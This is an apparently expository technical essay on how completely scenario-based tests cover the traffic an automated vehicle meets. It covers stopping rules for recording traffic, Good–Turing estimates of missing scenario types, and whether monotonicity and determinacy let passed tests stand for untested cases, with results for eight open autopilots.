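Coverage is how much of a declared scenario space the tests reach. The space is complete if it contains everything that occurs in the operational design domain. A tester can run every cut-in with a gap of 10 to 40 metres and still have an incomplete space, because on a real road a trailer may come loose from the car that cuts in. Running more of the declared tests never reveals a missing type. Someone has to find a situation that fits none of the declared types, by observing traffic or thinking about it.

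De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp use "complete" more narrowly in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, to mean data without missing values. A database can have high coverage and still lack the paths of road users that the sensors failed to record.

*Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts* (2024) points out that it is hard to check whether lists written by experts are complete, because the experts do not formally state their assumptions and reasoning. Recorded traffic is another kind of evidence. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues ask how to tell when researchers have recorded enough traffic and how far a data set is from complete.

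### A stopping rule for recording traffic

Hauer and colleagues base their rule on the coupon collector's problem. A collector buys football stickers, one random picture per packet, and wants to know how many packets it takes to own every picture. In driving, the scenario types are the pictures and the recorded scenarios are the packets. The rule has four steps:

1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and count how often each occurs.
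2. Suppose that one more type exists, with a chosen probability p, and scale down the other probabilities so that they all add up to 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has come up, including the invented one. Repeat this many times and find the number of draws, S, that is enough in a share t of the repetitions.
4. Stop recording if the data already contain more than S scenarios and no new type has appeared.

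If the invented type is much rarer than all the known ones, the collector will almost certainly have seen the known ones first, and the simulation reduces to a formula. The chance that S independent scenarios include none of a type with probability p is (1 − p)^S. Setting this to 1 − t gives

S = ln(1 − t) / ln(1 − p)

For t = 0.95, S is about 3/p, for the same reason that a road test needs three times the mean distance between collisions. The table compares the formula with Hauer and colleagues' simulations at this value of t. Three of their four sets of types are invented, and the fourth, the city set with 6 types, comes from American driving data.

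| p | Formula | Highway, 15 types | Highway, 45 types | City, 6 types | City, 30 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,994 | 2,991 | 3,001 | 3,063 | 46,007 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 29,966 | 30,312 | 29,988 | 47,876 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 332,544 | 333,595 | 299,330 | 299,600 |

Most simulations agree closely with the formula. The last column differs because 15 of the types in the 30-type city set have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. When p is larger than 0.0005, the collector spends most of the time waiting for known types.

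The two highway results for p = 0.00001 are 11% above the formula. Chance does not explain the difference, since repeated simulations varied by less than 1%. The known highway types do not explain it either, since their probabilities are all far higher than p. The simulation may have used a slightly wrong value, since a probability of 0.000009 would give 332,858.

Hauer and colleagues simulated the process because they knew of no formula for the chance of having seen every type. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) applies the coupon collector's problem to random testing and uses an exact formula. For two unseen types with probability p each, the chance of having seen both after S draws is 1 − 2(1 − p)^S + (1 − 2p)^S. At p = 0.001, reaching 95% takes about 3,670 draws, compared with 2,994 for a single type. The formula has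 a term for every possible subset of types, or about 35 trillion terms for 45 types, so simulation is still the practical choice for long lists.

### What the rule assumes

The formula requires independent samples, but scenarios recorded on the same drive share weather, road and traffic. Suppose 50,000 scenarios come from 500 drives with 100 scenarios each. Snow falls on one drive in 200, and 2% of the scenarios on a snowy drive are cut-ins on snow. This type therefore has an overall probability of 0.0001, so 50,000 independent samples would miss it only 0.7% of the time. The 500 drives would miss it about 11% of the time, mostly because no snow falls on any of them. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that they assume independence.

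They also acknowledge that it is hard to choose p in advance. One way is to work back from the harm an unseen type could do. Suppose a car meets one scenario per kilometre and collides every time it meets the unseen type. German drivers average 3.85 million km between collisions, so if the unseen type made up more than one in 3.85 million scenarios, it alone would make the car collide more often than human drivers do. For that threshold, the formula requires about 11.5 million km of recordings, the same distance a car would have to drive without a collision in a road test.

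The rule still has two advantages over a road test: cars with human drivers can record the traffic, and the recordings remain useful when the software changes. The required distance is also shorter if the system handles most situations it was not tested on. If it collides in only one of 100 encounters with the unseen scenario type, p can be a hundred times larger and about 115,000 km are enough.

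The rule also depends on what counts as a type. In the American data behind the city set with 6 types, researchers had defined the types by hand and assigned the recordings to them. Hauer and colleagues note that this prevents the discovery of new types. For example, a recording of a trailer coming loose would probably have been assigned to an existing type.

### What the 99% means

One of Hauer and colleagues' examples has 50,000 recorded scenarios, while the rule requires 46,561 for p = 0.0001 and t = 0.99. They conclude that "with a probability of 99% there exists no new scenario" with a probability of 0.0001 or higher. But 99% is the chance that the recordings would contain such a type if it existed. The chance that none exists also depends on how likely one was to begin with. If the tester initially thought it 50% likely that there was one such type, 46,561 scenarios without it reduce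 this to about 1%, but if the tester thought it 99% likely, they reduce it only to about 50%.

The 99% also applies to a single type with a fixed probability, while a tester wants to know about every type that might be missing. In *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, Painsky (2022) derives a limit that holds for all unseen types at once, however many there are. If a type the tester named beforehand does not appear in 50,000 independent samples, its probability is below 0.00006, with 95% confidence. By Painsky's formula, the limit for the most common of all the unseen types is about 0.00023. Lowering this limit to 0.0001 takes about 122,000 samples, four times as many as Hauer and colleagues' rule requires at the same confidence.

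Even an upper limit on the probability of each unseen type does little to limit their combined share of traffic. If 1,000 unseen types each have a probability of 0.00001, they make up 1% of all scenarios. At one scenario per kilometre, the car meets one of them every 100 km on average.

Still, after 50,000 scenarios, a tester would on average have seen 393 of these types, 303 of them exactly once. The rule's simulation gives a type seen once in 50,000 scenarios a probability of 1/50,000, and seeing it again with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 scenarios. Under the full rule, the tester must therefore continue at this confidence level as long as any known type has come up fewer than three times. The simple formula doesn't include this condition.

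### How much of traffic is missing from the list

The total probability of all unseen types is called the missing mass. The Good–Turing estimate of it is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples:

missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

Alan Turing developed this estimator while working to break the Enigma code, and Good published it in 1953 (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025, *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*). Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains simply why it works. If one scenario is removed from the data, its type is missing from the rest only if no other scenario has that type. The share of scenarios for which this is true is f₁/n, which is a good guess for the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type.

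If 25 types occur exactly once in 50,000 scenarios, the estimated missing mass is 0.05%. In the example with 1,000 rare types, 303 were seen once, so the estimate is 0.61%, which matches the 607 unseen types' actual share of traffic.

Chang and colleagues compare several confidence intervals for the estimate. The simplest 95% interval is the estimate ± 1.96 × √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. With 25 types seen once and 10 seen twice, it runs from about 0.024% to 0.076%. If no type occurs exactly once, the estimate is 0, but another of their intervals has an upper limit of 0.007% for the missing mass.

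Even with a missing mass of 0.05%, a system that failed in every unseen situation would have a failure rate of 0.0005 from these situations alone, nearly as high as the total of 0.00059 in the earlier example of cut-ins sorted into three clusters. If it failed in one unseen situation in ten, these situations would add 0.00005 to its failure rate.

The missing mass does not show how many types are missing. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. One of their lower bounds is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen once and twice. With 25 scenario types seen once and 10 seen twice, at least 31 types are probably still unseen. *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (Celin, 2019) applies three related estimators to recorded traffic, first to a part of the data with a known number of scenario classes and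 then to the whole database. Celin chose them because, unlike Hauer and colleagues' rule, they do not require the tester to assume how likely a new scenario is.

If most dangerous situations are extremely rare and very numerous, developers may not be able to afford to find enough of them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises this objection to the usual process of finding and fixing hazards one after another until the remaining risk seems acceptable. Good–Turing estimation can show that much is still missing, but not which of the missing types are dangerous.

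The Good–Turing estimate also needs independent samples. These are easier to get in software testing, where testers can generate as many random inputs as they want, than from traffic recordings, where scenarios from the same drive may be related. *STADS* (2018) treats distinct program behaviours as species. When no test has exposed an error, it uses the estimate as an upper bound on the risk that one remains undiscovered.

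*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that there is no estimator of the missing mass whose relative error, for every possible distribution of types, shrinks as data accumulate. This matters most when the missing mass is tiny, since an estimate can then be close in absolute terms but wrong by a large factor.

A more practical problem is that the tester can lower the estimate by merging types, just as merging can raise coverage. If "driving on a motorway" is the only type, the missing mass is 0. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the share of real use that falls into categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples, and shows that merging categories can lower this share but never raise it. The paper tests the measure on 1,533 five-second windows of recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting these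 by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples.

A low missing mass is meaningful only if the scenario types are fine enough to separate situations that the system might handle differently.

### Waiting for new clusters to stop appearing

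Kerber and colleagues propose recording traffic until clustering produces nothing new. They divide the collection into three partly overlapping phases:

- **Discovery:** new types of scenario appear and form new clusters.
- **Expansion:** variations of known types appear, and the clusters grow wider.
- **Convergence:** the clusters get denser, but they no longer widen and no new ones appear.

Collection ends when the clusters reach a set density, but Kerber and colleagues do not propose a value for it. They also say that the clustering would have to include manoeuvres other than lane changes.

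Watching for convergence is simple and requires no assumption about p, but common clusters can become very dense before a rare type appears. Kerber and colleagues extracted 46,681 scenarios from the highD recordings. In a sample of that many independent scenarios, a type with a probability of 0.00001 would have a 63% chance of being absent.

The tester can quantify convergence by fixing the list of types and then recording a set number of further scenarios. If 10,000 independent new scenarios all fit the list, the missing mass (the probability that a new scenario fits no listed type) is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, whether it consists of one type or a thousand. The tester has to choose the number beforehand, because someone who keeps recording, adds each new type to the list and stops after the first run of 10,000 without a new type may have been lucky.

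### Purer categories need more data

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied Hauer and colleagues' rule to their three codebooks for the highD recordings. The codebooks contain 64, 128 and 253 categories, produced by vector quantisation.

They measured purity by the ego vehicle's next manoeuvre, which could be staying in lane, changing lanes to the left or changing lanes to the right. An entropy of 0 means the network predicts a single manoeuvre for a category with certainty, and 1.585 means it considers all three equally likely. The table gives the average entropy for scenarios not used in training, and the number of scenarios the rule requires for t = 0.95.

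| Categories used | Entropy | Needed for p = 0.001 | Needed for p = 0.0001 | Needed for p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.56 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 0.53 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 0.35 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Categories became purer as their number rose, but at p = 0.001 the rule then required about nine times as much data. By the rule, the training set of 9,841 scenarios is enough for 64 categories at that p, but only about a third of what 128 categories require. The increase probably comes from categories with a single member. A type seen once in 9,841 scenarios has an estimated probability of about 0.0001, and about 29,500 scenarios are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

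This result is compatible with Hauer and colleagues' finding that the number of types made no difference, although Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues write that the two contradict each other. The number of types does not matter if the invented type is much rarer than all the others, but finer categories include rarer types. Hauer and colleagues' city set with 30 types shows the same effect. At p = 0.00001, where the invented type is the rarest, the three codebooks need almost the same amount of data.

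Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues call their figures approximate. They ran 100,000 simulations instead of the trillions their calculation required, and the standard deviations they report are 17% to 27% of the results. The increase from 64 to 128 categories at p = 0.001 is far larger than this, but the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that the data were balanced so that lane keeping and lane changes to each side were about equally common. Most vehicles on a motorway stay in their lane most of the time, so the category probabilities differ from those in real traffic. A lane-change category that makes up 0.1% of the balanced set is rarer on the motorway, and finding it would take more recordings than one would estimate from the table.

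The codebook cannot reveal a new type by itself either, because the network assigns every scenario to the nearest entry. If a car lost its trailer in front of the ego vehicle, the network would assign the event to whichever lane change or braking manoeuvre it resembled most. To detect such an event, the tester would have to set a limit on how far a scenario may lie from its entry, and the number of new types found would depend on that limit.

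Using fewer categories reduces the amount of recording a tester needs, but each category is then more likely to mix scenarios that the system handles differently. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between purity and completeness, and say there is no reliable measure yet for choosing the best number of categories.

### Traffic that nobody recorded

All of these calculations treat the recorded traffic as a sample of the traffic that the system will meet. Möhlmann and colleagues estimate the probability that a random real situation fits the catalogue, and they say that this estimate holds only relative to the recording process. If the recordings come from another place or an earlier time, a scenario type that is common where the system drives may have had no chance of appearing in them.

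Hauer and colleagues give examples of how driving differs between countries. Drivers on German motorways must keep to the right-hand lane where possible, while drivers in the United States need not, and some German motorways have no speed limit. Many European city centres have separate lanes for bicycles, while in India cars and bicycles mostly share the road. A list built from German recordings could pass every statistical check and still lack scenarios that occur daily in an Indian city.

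Kerber and colleagues respond to this by treating each location separately. They would record traffic at a reference location until the clusters converge, then require only part of that much data at similar roads. Similar roads have much the same layout and speed limits, among other things, but Kerber and colleagues do not say how alike the roads must be.

Traffic also changes over time. Recordings made between April and September may contain no snow. Alhuraish and colleagues measured smaller gaps ahead of Waymo's cars, which suggests that automated cars can change how people drive. Recordings made before automated cars were on the road may therefore understate how often close cut-ins happen to these cars.

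A missing region can make the estimate far too low. Suppose 8% of a system's planned driving is on mountain roads, but all 50,000 recorded scenarios come from flat country. A Good–Turing estimate of 0.05% then describes only the other 92%. The share of unseen situations in the whole domain could be anywhere from 0.046% to just over 8%, and another million scenarios from flat country would not bring the upper figure below 8%.

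The developer can exclude mountain roads from the operational design domain or record traffic there. If 3,000 independent mountain scenarios all fitted the list, at most about 0.1% of mountain scenarios would be of a type not on the list, with 95% confidence. But the developer first has to realise that mountains matter. Hauer and colleagues warn that their rule can show that more data are needed but cannot guarantee that the new data will contain the missing type. A developer who keeps recording in flat country is unlikely to find scenarios typical of mountains.

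## When one passed test can stand for many untested ones

Even with a complete list of scenario types, a tester can run only some of the scenarios of each type. To conclude that the system also handles the others, the tester needs an argument of this form:

1. The system passed every test in the set.
2. Every scenario in the declared space has a certain relation to one of these tests.
3. If the system passes a test, it also passes every scenario that has this relation to it.

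A finite set of tests shows that a system passes every scenario in the space if three statements hold: the system passes every test, every untested scenario is related in some chosen way to a test, and the system passes any scenario related to a test it passes. Running the tests establishes the first, and calculation can usually settle the second. The third is a claim about the system under test, and no finite number of passes proves it. If the relation is "belongs to the same cluster", the third statement means that clusters never mix passes and failures, which was false for the crashes that Sander and Lubbe clustered. Researchers have also tried relations in which the untested scenario is close to a passed test, is easier than one, or starts from a state that the car went through during one.

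### Small changes with small effects

Let m(x) be the safety margin in scenario x, such as the distance left between the ego vehicle and the car ahead at the closest point, with a negative value for a collision. Suppose that the margin changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two scenarios. If every scenario lies within ε of a test that the system passed with a margin above Lε, the system passes them all. For a scenario x and its nearest test t,

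m(x) ≥ m(t) − L × d(x, t) > Lε − Lε = 0

Here ε is the worst distance to a test, which also serves as a measure of coverage.

Take a system that reacts to a cut-in after half a second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the other car holds its speed. With a gap g and a closing speed v, the margin is

m = g − 0.5v − v²/16

Each extra metre of gap adds 1 metre of margin, and each extra metre per second of closing speed v reduces the margin by 0.5 + v/8 metres, which is at most 3 metres for closing speeds up to 20 metres per second. If the tester measures the distance between two cut-ins as the difference in gap plus three times the difference in closing speed, L is 1.

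Suppose the declared space contains gaps from 40 to 90 metres and closing speeds from 0 to 20 metres per second. The tester divides it into 25 rectangles, each 10 metres by 4 metres per second, and runs the scenario at the centre of each. Every scenario is within 5 metres and 2 metres per second of a test, so ε is 5 + 3 × 2 = 11. The smallest margin is 15.75 metres, in the test with a gap of 45 metres and a closing speed of 18 metres per second. This is above 11, so the tests prove that the system avoids a collision in every cut-in in the space.

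The proof depends on L. If the tester can only guarantee upper bounds on the rates of change that are twice as high, each test needs a margin of more than 22 metres. The test with the smallest margin then no longer covers its rectangle, and the tester has to add more tests in that corner.

Testing alone cannot establish that L is large enough, because the margin could drop sharply between two tests with similar margins. It can only show that L is too small, which happens when the margins of two tests differ by more than L times the distance between them. In the example, L comes from the physics of braking and from knowing how the system reacts. Ge and colleagues assume that a tester can ignore the difference between two scenarios that are close enough, which is the same premise without a numerical bound.

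### A planner that chooses between waiting and going

Suppose the ego vehicle has to cross a priority road on which a car is approaching at 15 metres per second. The ego vehicle needs four seconds to cross, during which the other car covers 60 metres. If the ego vehicle waits, it stops 8 metres short of the other car's path. If it goes first, the margin is the other car's starting distance minus 60 metres. The planning software slightly overestimates the ego vehicle's acceleration, so the ego vehicle goes first whenever the other car is at least 55 metres away.

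| Distance of the other car | Tested | Choice | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | Yes | Wait | 8 m |
| 54 m | Yes | Wait | 8 m |
| 57 m | No | Go | −3 m (collision) |
| 68 m | Yes | Go | 8 m |
| 82 m | Yes | Go | 22 m |

The car collides whenever the other car starts between 55 and 60 metres away, but the tester would declare the whole range from 40 to 82 metres safe. The tests are 14 metres apart, so every distance in that range is within 7 metres of a test. All four margins are above 7 metres, and the margin changes by at most 1 metre for each metre of starting distance as long as the car sticks to one choice.

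The premise fails at the switch, where the margin jumps from 8 to −5 metres. Even a planner that chose correctly, going from 63 metres on, would make the margin jump from 8 to 3 metres there, and no L could bound that change.

Part of the argument still holds if the tester records the car's choice in each test and draws conclusions only between tests with the same choice. This leaves the distances from 54 to 68 metres unresolved. A test halfway, at 61 metres, passes with 1 metre to spare, but the next one, halfway between 54 and 61, ends in a collision. This method still assumes that if the planner makes the same choice in two tests, it also makes that choice at every distance between them.

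### Hard cases and easier ones

Many testers reason that a system that passes a hard test will pass easier ones, a property mathematicians usually call monotonicity. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a system with this property "rational". They define "harder" for cases with the same road layout and the same starting state of the ego vehicle. Case A is at least as hard as case B if every manoeuvre that is safe in A is also safe in B. The manoeuvre a car used to pass A would therefore also work in B, but the car passes B only if it chooses that manoeuvre or another safe one.

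The researchers apply this to junctions, merges and lane changes in which the ego vehicle has to give way. Four numbers describe each case: the ego vehicle's speed, its distance from the point where the two paths meet, the distance from that point to the car arriving on the other path, and the distance from that point to the next car ahead on the ego vehicle's route. For given distances, the hardest case has the arriving car at the speed limit and the car ahead standing still. Any manoeuvre that is safe in this case is also safe if the arriving car is slower or the car ahead is moving.

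To go first safely, the ego vehicle must reach the meeting point before the arriving car and then be able to stop behind the stationary car ahead. Suppose it starts 36 metres from the meeting point at 5 metres per second, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and brakes at 5, while the arriving car travels at the speed limit of 15 metres per second. Ignoring the length of the cars, the ego vehicle reaches the meeting point after 4 seconds at 13 metres per second. The arriving car covers 60 metres in that time, and the ego vehicle needs 16.9 metres to stop. The hardest case in which it can go first therefore has the arriving car 60 metres from the meeting point and the stationary car 16.9 metres beyond it.

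If the system is monotone and passes this case by going first, it also passes every case in which both distances are at least as large. The test doesn't show what the system does when the arriving car is 50 metres away and only waiting is safe.

Passing an easy test shows little about a system. If the arriving car starts more than 108 metres away, the ego vehicle gets there first without changing its speed, so a system that never noticed the other car would also pass. In another example from the paper, two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same time. If the cars' distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, even the most careless driver passes.

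A tester who makes cases harder without calculating this limit can easily exceed it. One test generator produced 192 accidents in simulation, and a manual analysis cited in the paper attributed 151 of them to the other vehicles.

### Every state on the way

A passed test can also support a conclusion about the states the vehicle went through during the test. A car that stops safely from 30 metres per second slows through 27.5 on the way, and a tester may assume that it would also have stopped safely if started from that point. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a system determinate if, when started from any state it went through during a test, it completes the manoeuvre as it did in that test. Unlike a deterministic system, which has only one possible outcome in each situation, a determinate system may choose among several manoeuvres, but it has to carry out its choice consistently from every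 point along the way.

Braking at a constant rate has this property. At 5 metres per second squared, a car stops from 30 metres per second in 90 metres. It slows to 27.5 metres per second over the first 14.4 metres and stops over the remaining 75.6, the same distance it would need if it had started braking at 27.5 metres per second. More generally, a planner is determinate if it works out each step only from the current state of the car and its surroundings, not from how the manoeuvre began.

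### From an infinite space to a few tests

If both monotonicity and determinacy hold, a tester can reduce the four numbers that describe a junction case almost to one. Because of monotonicity, the tester needs to try only the hardest distances of the other two cars for a given starting state of the ego vehicle. The tester also needs to start only from the greatest distance at which the system begins the manoeuvre, because determinacy lets that run cover the shorter distances the ego vehicle then passes through.

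The tester still has to cover a continuous range of starting speeds. A faster start brings the ego vehicle to the meeting point sooner, but it also arrives faster and needs longer to stop. In the example with 36 metres to the meeting point, the limits are:

| Starting speed | Time to the meeting point | Speed there | Arriving car at least | Car ahead at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 4.0 s | 13.0 m/s | 60.0 m | 16.9 m |
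| 7 m/s | 3.4 s | 13.9 m/s | 51.7 m | 19.3 m |
| 9 m/s | 3.0 s | 15.0 m/s | 45.0 m | 22.5 m |

A vehicle starting at any speed from 5 to 9 can safely go first if the arriving car is at least 60 metres away and the car ahead is at least 22.5 metres beyond the meeting point. The slowest start determines the first distance, and the fastest start determines the second. The researchers therefore argue that two passed tests, one at each end of the speed range, cover all these cases.

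The two tests miss some cases in which going first is also safe, for example with a starting speed of 7 metres per second, the arriving car at 55 metres and the car ahead at 25 metres. A third test at 7 metres per second closes this gap. Coverage here means the share of cases with a safe way to go first that are accounted for by the tests, and dividing the speed range more finely raises it.

The definition of "harder" compares only cases with the same starting speed. The calculation therefore shows that a safe manoeuvre exists at 7 metres per second, but the tester must assume, with too little support, that the system would choose one there because it did so at 5 and 9.

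In practice, the tester doesn't know exactly how the car accelerates and brakes, so the researchers run several tests around the calculated limit. If the assumptions hold, the resulting guarantee covers one layout with one arriving car and one car ahead, but not a pedestrian at the same junction.

### Eight open autopilots

Li, Sifakis and colleagues checked both properties in simulation on eight openly available autopilots. Four are modular, with separate software for tasks such as planning: Baidu's Apollo, Autoware, and the autopilots of the simulators Carla and LGSVL. The other four are end-to-end systems, in which neural networks learn to turn sensor data into driving. The researchers varied the distances of the other cars in four scenario types: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing a junction with yield signs, and crossing a junction with traffic lights.

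| Autopilot | Kind | Failures on cases easier than one it passed | Highest failure rate at the switch from waiting to going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% (lane change) | 55.4% |
| Autoware | Modular | None | 61.2% |
| Carla | Modular | None | 47.5% |
| LGSVL | Modular | None | 58.1% |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) | 65.5% |
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% (traffic lights) | 60.3% |
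| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% (merge) | 71.5% |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% (merge) | 2.5% |

Five of the eight systems broke monotonicity, including all four end-to-end systems. In the scenario types where this happened, failures on easier cases made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests. These rates are low, but a tester who ran only the hardest case would have seen a pass and concluded that there were no failures on easier ones. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merging tests, which is safe but can hold up traffic.

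The failures in the last column are far more common. In these, the autopilot went although the arriving car was too close, as in the priority road example. These failures do not break monotonicity, and tests near the limit reveal them. LMDrive's rate is low partly because it failed at junctions for another reason, sometimes taking a different road from the one specified. These percentages are not failure rates in traffic, because the researchers chose the distances to explore the limit.

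An earlier study by the same researchers, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), found that each of the four end-to-end systems failed a test after passing a more critical one in at least one of four contexts. The study acknowledges that its method may miss defects in ordinary cases because it concentrates on critical ones.

Some autopilots also treated equivalent cases differently. They could pass a test, then fail it after the researchers rotated the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map without changing any distance or speed. LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when a second car followed at 45 metres. The second car should have made no difference, since the ego vehicle would have merged ahead of both.

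The results for determinacy were worse. Only one of the eight autopilots, LGSVL, was determinate when braking, and none was determinate when accelerating. Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it passed through that speed while braking from 30. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 metres.

At 27.5 metres per second, a car covers 26 metres in just under a second, so a delay of that length before the brakes take hold would be enough to explain Apollo's result. A car that is already braking has already gone through this delay. If the delay is the cause, Apollo may be consistent, and the description of its state should include how hard it is braking. But a tester who describes the state only by speed and distance would still be wrong by 26 metres.

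The accelerating Carla autopilot shows how this can cause a crash. It started 11.05 metres from the meeting point at 5 metres per second, with the arriving car 27.6 metres away and a stationary car 12.6 metres beyond the junction. It went first and passed the test. At 2.7 metres into that test, it was travelling at 6.3 metres per second and the arriving car was 20.75 metres away. When the researchers started a new test from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the arriving car.

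### How far this carries over to commercial systems

The failure rates probably do not carry over to commercial systems, since a car that misjudged half of its close calls at yield signs could not have achieved anything like Waymo's crash record. The causes are more general, because any planner that chooses between waiting and going must switch from one to the other at some point, brakes take time to act on any car, and learned software can react to details that should not matter. The study therefore does not show how often commercial systems break these premises, but it gives good reason not to assume that they hold.

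A company could check monotonicity on its own system by running easier versions of the hard tests it has passed. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails fewer than one in 1,000 of the easier cases, the company would have to run about 3,000 of them, drawn at random, without a failure. But it would then have tested the easier cases directly and would no longer need monotonicity to infer those results from the hard tests. It would also have to repeat the check for each new version of the system.

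Monotonicity and determinacy therefore save tests only if engineers have reason to expect them from the way the system works. Li, Sifakis and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to have both properties. For simple braking and accelerating, engineers can achieve determinacy by calculating every step from the current state. Monotonicity seems possible in theory for systems built from separately designed parts, but the researchers find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end system.

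They add that the safety guarantees required of automated vehicles, which they put at around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, seem impossible without such a design. This is persuasive for guarantees based on selected tests. Evidence from road mileage doesn't depend on either property, but collecting enough to show this rate would take a long time. By the rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour takes 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at the 25 miles per hour that Kalra and Paddock assumed. That is nearly 28 times the distance Waymo reports.

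### Hungar's criterion for enough coverage

From the arguments so far, a tester can work out which untested scenarios a passed test covers. In *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees*, Hungar (2020) works towards a rule for when to stop testing, starting from a finite list of logical scenarios.

Hungar derives a coverage criterion from assumptions about how the system works internally and how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically. A simulation procedure explores the scenario space until it meets this criterion. If some additional conditions also hold, the tests are then sufficient to assert that the system is safe. The outline *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage* adds the concept of an exploration procedure that achieves this coverage, which Hungar was still implementing and testing.

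The guarantee has the same form as the one from bounded change. If the assumptions and conditions hold and the simulations meet the criterion, the system is safe throughout the listed logical scenarios. This is a stronger conclusion than a coverage percentage can support, because it concerns the results of untested scenarios and not only how close they are to a test. But someone still has to show that the actual software satisfies the assumptions, since a planner that violates them could pass the whole procedure.

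### Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A tester who cannot justify a strict premise can still make a probabilistic claim about untested scenarios. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) divides a parameter space into regions and marks each as safe, unsafe or unknown at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%. The method trains a surrogate model to predict test results and uses conformal inference, a statistical technique, to determine how far to trust the predictions.

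Suppose a tester has fitted a surrogate for one region, then runs 99 further tests drawn at random from the same region and records how far each predicted margin was from the real one. If the 95th smallest of these 99 errors is 0.8 metres, there is at least a 95% probability that the prediction for one more random scenario will be off by no more than 0.8 metres. This is because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. If the surrogate predicts a margin above 0.8 metres everywhere in the region, the tester can mark the region safe. If the predictions are mixed, the tester divides the region and tries again.

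This argument doesn't require the margin to change gradually, and it works even with a poor surrogate, which only produces larger errors and more unknown regions. But its guarantee applies to a random scenario from the region, not to every scenario. Up to about 5% of a region marked safe may fail, and these failures may all lie together. At the priority road, a region 120 metres wide could be marked safe even if it contained the 5-metre band of collisions, which would take up only 4% of it.

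On a model of an F-16 aircraft in level flight, the method marked 67.18% of the parameter space safe and 32.81% unsafe. On another test problem, two ways of dividing the space produced different-looking maps with similar shares of safe and unsafe space.

Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid fixed regions. Their method, GUARD, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untested scenario from the results of similar tests and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. If the predicted margin is μ, the uncertainty σ and the margin required to pass γ, the probability of a pass is

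Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The tester sets a threshold, α. Scenarios whose probability of passing is at least α form the pass region, those whose probability of failing is at least α form the fail region, and the others remain unknown.

For example, suppose the car must stay at least 1 metre from everyone else, and the model predicts 1.5 metres for an untested scenario. With an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, the probability of a pass is 84%, so the scenario falls in the pass region if α is 0.7 but is unknown if α is 0.95. With an uncertainty of 1 metre, the probability is 69%, and the scenario is unknown for both values of α.

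After 200 tests to explore the space, GUARD chooses each new test where 0.5σ − |μ − γ| is largest, which favours scenarios whose outcome is uncertain or close to the border between passing and failing. Tu and colleagues tested it on a motion planner in ten logical scenarios, such as cut-ins and merges, each with five parameters and 1,000 tests. They estimated the true results by running each scenario over a fine grid. The table gives averages over the ten scenarios, with α set to 0.7 for GUARD.

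| Method | Space marked pass or fail | Share of all failures marked as failures | Share of marked passes that really fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Pairwise | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD did much better than the other methods, but it still missed about four in ten failures. The averages imply that it marked roughly a quarter of all failures as passes and left the other missed failures unknown. About one in 17 scenarios in its pass region fails. That rate would be alarming if such scenarios were common in traffic, and the method does not weight scenarios by how often they occur. Raising α makes the pass region more reliable but leaves more of the scenario space unknown.

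The poor result for conformal inference may be due to selection. The 95% figure applies to a random scenario from a region chosen beforehand, but a tester who divides the space and then looks only at regions marked safe is partly picking regions where the few tests happened to go well.

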